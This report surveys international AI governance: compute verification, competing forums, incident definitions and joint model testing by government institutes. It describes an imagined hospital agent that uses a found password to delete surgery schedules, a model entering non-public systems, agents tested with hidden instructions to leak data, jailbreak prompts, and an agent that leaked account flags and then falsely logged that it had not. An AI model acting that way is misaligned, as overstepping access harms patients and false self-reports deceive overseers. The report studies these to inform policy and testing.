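The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors measure samples of it, seal containers and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries to this accounting, controls on the chip supply chain to limits on uranium enrichment, and power monitoring to environmental sampling. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) makes similar comparisons, going through the agency's methods one by one.

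The comparison with nuclear safeguards works best for tracking materials, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical, few organisations can make them, and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. The IAEA's experience in Iraq also shows how important hidden sites are. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material. After the war, they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at the same complex they had been visiting. The agency later gained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them.

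The comparison with nuclear environmental sampling is much weaker. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later, whereas a finished computation leaves no trace outside the computers. A power meter is useful only if someone installed it before the computation began. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a piece of uranium is, but a chip that trained a banned model looks the same as one used for permitted work.

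The most serious difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which produce most frontier models, choose which of their civilian facilities the agency may inspect. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is therefore a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty that banned certain missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked large shipments as they left, but had no access to the production lines.

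The superpowers found it harder to check the warheads themselves. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure a sealed container and, like the proposed tests of secret models, give only a yes or no answer, in this case whether the container held more than a certain amount of weapons plutonium. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. Each side had to be sure that the device would protect its secrets and give correct results. That would probably be harder with AI chips, which are far more complicated than radiation detectors.

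### Intrusion, cost and time

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who may enter any room and read any file don't need special devices, but they might also steal what they see. Better tools reduce this conflict between verification and secrecy but don't remove it, because a network monitor can itself be used to spy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, considers how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. Data centres that serve the armed forces will probably remain the hardest to open to inspectors.

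The cost depends on how precise the checks have to be. Putting a sensor on every chip would require millions of sensors, while putting one on every server rack would be much cheaper but could miss more. Research has received little money so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a broader group.

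Harack and colleagues judged what states could check in 2025 and what they could check after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips with another state | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate work in data centres | No | Yes |
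| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, but such forecasts depend on somebody making the effort. The technical tools were still not ready to deploy in 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a blog post by David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise. David adds that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again. This would matter for proposals such as the one from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs but keep current AI applications available.

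Delay also makes verification harder, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in four years, even if the chips themselves did not improve. To keep detecting such models, the two states would have to keep lowering the size limit and inspecting smaller sites, until they reached ordinary businesses and universities.

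Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They think it should be used to oversee the newest models, so that governments have time to understand them and prepare defences before others can build the same thing. The rule on testing before release would last somewhat longer, since it can apply to a model of any size. But as more developers became able to build dangerous models, inspectors would have to find every one of these developers, and many would have no reason to announce what they had built.

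## Competing forums and incompatible definitions

Even if states agreed on what to inspect, they would still need an organisation to run the inspections. At least eight international forums dealt with AI governance in late 2026, and none could inspect a developer or stop a dangerous model. They also use different definitions, which makes their information hard to combine.

### Who does what

International forums multiplied quickly in 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, within about six weeks that summer G7 leaders met in Évian, the US State Department hosted a summit on technology supply chains, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China launched a new organisation in Shanghai.

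| Forum | Members | Mandate | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | Yearly reports on the evidence, for three years | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discussion, with one more session in May 2027 | Nothing |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Code of conduct and a reporting framework for developers | Nothing |
| OECD | 38 countries | Principles, definitions and data on incidents | Nothing from companies |
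| AI summits | Varies by host, about 90 countries in 2026 | A declaration each time, next in Geneva in 2027 | Nothing |
| International Network | Nine countries and the European Commission | Methods for testing models | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members | Capacity building, shared standards and rules for civilian AI | Yearly payments from members, once in force |
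| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy | Nothing |

The UN has the widest membership, but its future in this field is uncertain because the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. The scientific panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise its evidence. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the Dialogue's work on safety, complain that the scientists and diplomats work separately and want a formal way to bring the panel's findings into the talks before May.

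WAICO is China's project. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, followed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, 38 countries had signed and China had become the first member to ratify, according to Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun.

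Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO's functions include matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, building capacity, and aligning national rules and technical standards. None of them involves inspecting or penalising anyone. A council of all members decides by consensus. If it can't reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could adopt a decision.

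The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two more countries could therefore join China in settling the organisation's procedures and first budget before the other 35 have a vote. Magliveras warns that the organisation's future will be in doubt if few others follow.

Experts at a forum that Tanner and colleagues convened in July called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had few African participants. The claim about African participation looks wrong, since 13 of the first 37 signatories were African. The "optics exercise" criticism may also prove too harsh. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to 5,000 training places for developing countries, which is more definite than anything in the New Delhi declaration. However, the training may be in using AI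 rather than governing it.

Pax Silica, the American-led grouping, began in December 2025 with seven countries, including Britain, Japan and Israel, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The founding text is a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies (Elcano Royal Institute, *Pax Silica*). To support the initiative, the State Department plans grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial at Panama's ports.

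Supply chains and safety are separate subjects that overlap. In November, ten Pax Silica countries signed a further declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Preventing theft of model weights, which companies promised the White House in 2023, would serve that aim.

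### What the spread costs

Duplicated reporting is the most obvious problem with competing forums, but a company of OpenAI's size can handle some extra forms. OpenAI signed the Paris Call and the company pledges at Seoul and New Delhi, reports under the G7 framework, follows the EU's code of practice, and must publish a safety framework under Californian law. These requirements overlap so much that a single framework can meet several of them.

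The burden is probably heavier for small governments. Kenya belongs to the International Network, signed the WAICO agreement, attended the G7 summit as a partner country and has a seat in the UN Dialogue. Its few AI specialists could have spent much of June and July at meetings. Nobody appears to have measured this burden, and Kenya may think taking part is worthwhile, since each forum could bring money or training.

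A second danger is that signatories choose the forum with the weakest requirements. Google and Meta signed the lenient New Delhi commitments but not the Paris Call. However, they had also accepted the stricter Seoul text, so the existence of a lenient forum alone can't explain why they didn't sign the Paris Call.

The same thing can happen between national laws. In December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images per hour of real people, including minors, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that hosts Grok. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, xAI responded by blocking such images only where they are illegal. This is good evidence that a developer may do only the minimum each country requires,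 but weaker evidence that the number of forums is to blame, because one big forum would have changed little unless its members had also agreed to outlaw the images.

Governments can also join a lenient group without lowering their own standards. The statement that 35 countries signed in June was a Pax Silica text that favoured growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The EU joined Pax Silica the same week, but its duties for frontier developers stayed in force.

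The third problem, the absence of important states, has the strongest support. Of the forums in the table, only the UN bodies and the summits include both the United States and China. China is outside the International Network, so if testers in London found that a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, they would have no counterpart in Beijing to contact through the Network. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September could eventually fill part of that gap, but only for those two countries.

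China's absence matters less in Pax Silica, because the members want to depend less on Chinese supplies and keep sensitive technology from leaking, and Chinese membership would defeat that purpose. A few countries have avoided choosing a side. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the WAICO agreement and joined Pax Silica within a month. Still, some of the July experts feared that the two projects together would lead governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

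### The case for many small forums

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024) that a single powerful AI agency is unlikely to work in the near term, because great powers compete over AI and the institutions that would have to create the agency are already gridlocked. They described the existing arrangement as a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, and recommended strengthening it by improving coordination and capacity.

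Disarmament offers evidence for their view. The UN-linked Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so any of its 65 members can block it. As a result, it has not produced a treaty since it negotiated the nuclear test ban in 1996. Frustrated with consensus talks on landmines, a smaller group of governments wrote its own treaty in 1997, and more than 160 states have joined. The smaller group achieved far more than the Conference, but its treaty does not bind the states with the largest armies. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine.

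An AI treaty without the United States and China would have a worse version of this problem. Giving up mines makes a country's own fields safer, but a country that gives up dangerous AI models is still exposed to those that others build.

Later writers differ in how far they agree with Roberts and colleagues. Chatham House is more pessimistic and thinks lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. It also warns that consensus at the UN tends to produce the weakest text everyone can accept. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a treaty coalition led by Washington and Beijing, which would be nearly the opposite of a loose network. One of the July experts compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra of existing bodies, which is close to what Roberts and colleagues wanted.

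Their argument works best for tasks that a few countries can usefully do alone, such as developing tests, and works poorly for limits on capabilities. It also depends on the forums being able to use one another's information, and incident reporting shows that they are far from able to do so.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that on 3 February 2027 a hospital in Lyon asks an AI agent built on a Californian company's frontier model to tidy up its appointment records. The agent finds an administrator's password, enters the surgery-planning system without permission and deletes the week's schedule. Staff restore the schedule from a backup after nine hours. They have to postpone sixty operations, but nobody is hurt. The model's developer learns of the incident the same day.

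The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) counts an event as an AI incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The disruption at the hospital qualifies. It is probably not a "serious" incident, because a disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible to count as one. The definition doesn't oblige anyone to report incidents. The OECD's public database relies mainly on news articles, so the case would appear there only if journalists heard of it.

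California's law, SB 53, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
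- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Lyon case fits none of these, so the developer does not have to report it to California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses almost the same definition and would not require a report either.

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice gives its signatories specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The agent's break-in probably qualifies, although the developer could argue that nine hours of disruption was not serious.

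The reporting duties change if, during those nine hours, the hospital sends away a patient with internal bleeding who suffers lasting injury because of the delay. California and New York would then require a report, provided the agent's behaviour counts as a loss of control, because their laws place the duty on the developer and do not appear to limit it to harm inside the state.

| Rules | Nobody hurt | Patient injured | Deadline | Recipient |
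|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | An incident, but no duty to report | A serious incident, but no duty to report | None | Nobody |
| New York | No report | Report | 6 February (72 hours) | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code | Probably a report | Report | 8 February (5 days) | AI Office |
| California | No report | Report | 18 February (15 days) | Office of Emergency Services |

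The agent did the same thing in both versions, and the first is just as useful a warning about the model, but American officials would hear about it only if a patient arrived at the wrong time. A similar gap could affect real cases. The OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian medical statistics service in 2026 injured nobody as far as is known, so California's definition would have required a report only if the model had also deceived the company's monitors in the way the law describes.

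California's fourth category does cover some near misses. If the agent had falsified its logs to hide the break-in from the developer, California might require a report even if no one was hurt. But the developer would first have to conclude that its model had become materially more dangerous, a conclusion it has reasons to avoid.

These differences also make the statistics hard to compare. From 2027, California is to publish yearly anonymised summaries of the reports it receives. If California counts five incidents and the EU counts fifty, the gap might be due entirely to their definitions. Because the summaries will omit names, outsiders could not tell how many of California's five were among the EU's fifty.

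Just Security proposes that safety institutes, including a Chinese one, commit to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. Under current rules, the institutes might have nothing to exchange by then, because even New York, which has the shortest of the three ordinary deadlines, gives developers 72 hours to report. The proposal would need a rule requiring companies to report sooner and an agreed definition of the harms that trigger it.

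### Common definitions

Jurisdictions can agree on definitions. Experts at the July forum noted that New York and California had coordinated on what counts as an incident, so a developer can now decide once whether an event qualifies and send similar reports to both states.

But New York gave up broader coverage. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 included cases in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version might have covered the Lyon case even with nobody hurt. When two authorities align their rules, they can settle on the narrower one, and then neither covers the events it leaves out.

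Governments could avoid some of this by using the same reporting form while keeping their own thresholds. The OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025, and the group updating the G7's reporting framework is encouraging wider use of the OECD's categories. If every authority recorded the model, the date, the type of harm, its severity and whether it had been contained, analysts could count California's cases by the EU's standard, at least for events reported to California. To include other events, California would have to ask for more reports.

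A shared definition makes accident reports comparable, but it doesn't make them prompt or accurate. Since 1990, nuclear officials have used a common scale from 0 to 7, introduced by the International Atomic Energy Agency and an OECD agency, to tell the public how bad an accident is. But governments rate their own accidents. Japan rated Fukushima at 5 a week after the disaster in March 2011 and didn't raise the rating to 7 until April.

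### Shared scientific assessments

Governments may find it easier to agree on definitions if they first agree on the risks. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is the main attempt to build that agreement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the second full edition, published in February 2026, and more than 100 experts from over 30 countries contributed to it. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses.

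The UN panel's first report, from July, covers more ground, including culture and the environment, but identifies many of the same dangers. Both reports also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risk before release. The July experts credited the two reports with some of the convergence they saw between forums. The reports' agreement carries less weight because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and both reports draw on the same small body of research.

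The safety report's influence on some rules can be traced. California's governor commissioned an expert study of frontier AI, published in June 2025, that used the safety report's categories of risk. SB 53 drew on that study three months later, but the law covers only catastrophic harms and leaves out most systemic risks. In the EU, Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety part of the code of practice. Ideas from the safety report could have reached the code through him, though he might have brought the same ideas without the report.

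The evidence for China is weaker. Experts at the July forum said anonymously that the report's three categories appear in Chinese AI law and guide how officials track risks. The published summary does not name a law, and China has no general AI law yet. The closest official text is probably the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document updated in September 2025. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its application, and wider effects that follow from its use. The last group resembles the report's systemic risks, and the framework also covers weapons and loss of control. But the framework's first version, from September 2024, already had its own scheme before the first full edition of the international report came out, so Chinese and foreign experts may have reached similar lists by studying the same technology.

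Even direct influence on categories would not settle what governments should do. Two countries can both list loss of control as a risk and still disagree about whether the Lyon agent was out of control. For climate change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes methods for calculating a country's emissions, and the Paris Agreement's rules require governments to use them, so a tonne of methane is counted the same way in every report. The UN's AI panel could similarly publish standard definitions of incidents without recommending any policy. Its planned briefs cover the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, but not incident definitions.

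Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD principles, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. This would save years of drafting, but the texts overlap mostly on general aims, so a baseline limited to what they share would be about as vague as they are. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also suggest that small groups of countries run joint trials of new rules, as financial regulators already do with new products. In a trial of incident reporting, the countries could start with a case like the one in Lyon and ask each regulator what it would have wanted to know, and when.

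### The Manchester Compact and the UN's one-year call

Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Its main contribution would be to bring together the right members. The G20 is far smaller than the UN but includes both leading AI powers, the United States and China, along with the EU, India and most other large economies.

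Britain has not published a draft, but the clause on disclosure could be useful even if the rest stays general. G20 governments could adopt one incident form, name an office in each country to receive reports, and include near misses like the first version of the Lyon case. They would not have to agree on limits on what developers may build. But the G20 works by consensus, its declarations are not binding, and President Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

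A week before the British announcement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The oversight would be new, since no existing forum can check on a developer or a government. A UN framework would also give a say to the many countries outside the G20, which will use frontier models they did not build.

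Guterres's deadline is optimistic. The UN Dialogue meets again in May, about halfway through the year, but its mandate is to discuss AI governance, not to negotiate a treaty. Washington has rejected central control of AI by international bodies, and China is unlikely to let outside inspectors examine its developers' model weights. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments for almost all of the remaining time.

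## Joint testing by government institutes

Institutes in several countries can run the same test on the same model and compare results, even though no international body can inspect an AI developer. At Bletchley, governments promised pre-release testing, and at Seoul they called for a network of institutes. The International Network has since completed three joint exercises and a shared guide to testing, and two members have run a smaller follow-up. Pre-release testing has developed separately, through agreements between individual governments and companies.

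### The Network and its new name

The U.S. Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the United States became its first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024), a fact sheet for the meeting, lists four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. The ten members also agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Reproducibility is the easiest of these to check, because someone else can repeat the assessment and compare the results.

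At the time, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. USAID, the American aid agency, was to provide $3.8 million of this. The Trump administration closed the agency the following year.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, removed "AI safety" from the Network's name and narrowed its purpose to the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The original mission statement had also covered ways to reduce the risks. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

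The narrower purpose may have helped to keep the United States involved, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to count a model's correct answers. The American testing centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the centre's aims in the Network as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

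| Results published | Members named | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore, with input from others | Mathematics, reading and languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Safeguards in ten languages, and cyberattacks |
| July 2025 | The same nine | Agents: data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks |
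| June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Agents: data leaks in routine office work |

### One model, three scores

In the autumn 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had released. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The institutes wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same results. They knew the benchmarks were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

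On a set of school mathematics problems, the American team at first measured 96.4% of the model's answers as correct, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and read through the answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024), the gap came from different limits on answer length and from differences in how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

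An error of this size would matter a great deal if governments agreed on risk thresholds. With a threshold of 92%, a software fault would have led Singapore to clear a model that the other two institutes would have flagged.

The second disagreement came from differences in prompting, not a mistake. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, which is what a regulator worried about skilled attackers needs to know. A hospital buying a chatbot may need the British score, which is closer to what an ordinary user might get. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which of these they want to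 measure.

Only the American team ran the pilot's third test, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, which a network of countries can supply more easily than a single institute.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, the members checked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

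Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model graded every response, and then each institute had people grade the responses in the languages it knew. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that, by the human grades, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. Surprisingly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

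The automated grader was the bigger problem. Its verdicts differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. It often accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair belonging to a named man at a given address and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because of that advice, but the human grader rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

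The Network's first summary, from February 2025, linked such errors especially to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures only partly support this, since the rate of disagreement was highest for Japanese, which has plenty of data.

Human grading also has difficulties. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts written to test misuse no longer tested it. Most languages had few graders, and the reported results come from a single run.

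In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using English, Japanese and Korean versions of the tasks. This time the members agreed on the instructions and software beforehand, so they avoided much of the repair work they had needed after the pilot.

It is uncertain how much the United States contributed. The February summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), credits it with input and analysis on the cyberattack tests. But the full report and the Australian government's page on the exercise do not name it as a participant, and neither do the published lists for the July exercise. A notice from Japan AISI, the Japanese institute, mentions ten countries, but that may be the Network's total membership. The change of American government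 in January 2025 is an obvious possible reason for the omissions, though neither the Network nor the US government appears to have given one.

### Testing agents

An AI agent uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task in several steps, so testers have to watch what it does as well as what it writes. The Network's third exercise, published at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, had two parts.

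In the first, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that the agents could do no real harm. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In a third kind, the user was careless, for example asking the agent to post a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

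The members divided up the rest of the work. France contributed existing tasks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English results, and six members translated and graded.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the first agent passed 46% of the tasks and the second 23%, on average across the languages. A failure did not necessarily mean that an agent had behaved dangerously, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the careless tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong for technical reasons. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and a more capable agent could score better without being more cautious.

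Differences between the languages are also hard to interpret. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Translation added errors too, because a tool could stop working if someone translated a name in the task but not in the tool's code. Agents scored slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the first agent's results.

Automated grading was less reliable than it had been for conversations. The two grading models disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and for one model the rate was 41% in its worst language. The models were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, people tended to fail it for having started, while the models sometimes passed it because it had not finished. In Mandarin, though, both models were stricter than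 people. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

Britain's institute, UK AISI, led the second part, on cyberattacks. It ran the tests with the institutes of Australia and the EU, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped study the records of what the agents had done. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. That result probably applies only to the two models tested, since UK AISI warned a year later that tests with low token limits may understate what newer models can do. The testers also found bugs in the simulated computers, which the agents ran into on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

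### The same twelve tasks in Singapore and South Korea

The whole Network appears not to have run a fourth exercise, but Singapore and South Korea continued the work on data leaks. They jointly designed twelve routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. Each institute then built its own version of the test and ran the same three agents through it. They corrected the main flaw of the previous exercise by scoring correctness and safety separately, and excluded safety questions that an agent never got far enough to reach.

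The separation proved useful because agents often did the task correctly but leaked information while doing it. In one refund case, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about the warning flags on their account, then listed the flags in its message. It recorded afterwards that it had not revealed them, so a tester who read only the final report would have passed the agent.

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that no agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. On one set of tasks, the best agent was both correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version, but no agent did better than 35.0% in Korea's. The institutes had tried to align the two versions but built them independently, so some difference was to be expected. They agreed on which agent was safest overall but not on which was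 most accurate. For now, rankings may be more consistent between countries than scores, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write a numerical threshold into an agreement.

### What the members agreed in July 2026

The Network completed its first guide to good practice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, around the time of its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. All ten members, including the United States, belong to the group that issued it. The guide is for outside evaluators who want to run existing tests that software can grade. Among other things, it tells them to:

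- decide what they want to measure, and why, before choosing a test;
- avoid tests that are too easy to separate the best models, or whose answers a model may have seen in training;
- compare a sample of automated grades with human ones;
- run each question several times and report the uncertainty;
- keep full records, including the exact model version and whether its safeguards were on;
- look for cheating, such as a model that finds the answers online.

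Much of this comes directly from problems in the joint exercises. The guide also builds on an American draft, NIST's AI 800-2, so the United States considerably influenced the result, even though it is not listed as a participant in the later exercises.

If testers keep adjusting their instructions to a model until it does well on a set of questions, its score on those questions will be too high. In one of its more specific rules, the guide therefore suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustments and saving the rest for the final score. This makes the final score imprecise when the test is small. With 100 questions, only 20 to 30 remain, and a score of 50% on 25 questions has a standard error of ten percentage points. The members acknowledge that the right split depends on the number of questions.

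The guide leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks. It does not cover agents in detail, and it omits attempts to break safeguards, expert assessment of specialised skills, tests of a model's tendency to behave badly, and trials of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also does not explain how to interpret results, although finding common approaches to this was one of the Network's four founding priorities. Two institutes could therefore follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

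The members listed five open questions in February 2026, and three institutes have since published their own answers to some of them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold material such as test questions on weapons. France's advises evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test is meant to inform, and then start with light tests. Singapore's paper covers testing whole products instead of bare models. It remains unsettled whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, which matters for a country like Kenya. The Network plans to work on agents next.

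The clearest result of this work is better testing methods. The members found errors that no institute would easily have noticed alone, and each exercise corrected something in the one before. After the second exercise, for example, they stopped showing human graders the automated grades, which might have influenced the graders' judgment. Companies have taken some notice too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief on testing in different languages, links to the Network's multilingual report. But the members have made the most progress towards agreement on the simplest tests, while developers are now selling agents, which need more complex ones.

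### Whether members became more capable

South Korea offers the best evidence that institutes learn from joint testing. In the second exercise, its staff mainly translated and graded. In the third, they also ran their own experiments on models of different sizes, and in 2026 they built a complete test environment. All four Koreans credited on the 2026 study had contributed to both earlier exercises. South Korea has a large technology industry and might have developed these skills anyway, but steady progress by the same people makes it likely that joint testing contributed.

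Kenya's role also grew. It first worked on Kiswahili responses, and later wrote fraud tasks and studied records of cyberattack tests. But Singapore ran the fraud tests and three other members ran the cyberattack tests, so Kenya's part does not show whether its institute could test a model alone. Australia relied partly on researchers outside government. For the second exercise, it drew on four research groups and companies as well as its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Using outside researchers is a sensible way to find scarce experts, though the institute itself may learn less.

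The Network has not published any measurement of its members' skills before and after the exercises. A simple one would be to give every institute the same model and an unfamiliar test, and see how many get the same result without help.

### Testing before release

The joint exercises used models that were already public or that the Network did not name. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, and the American and British institutes have obtained it through their own agreements.

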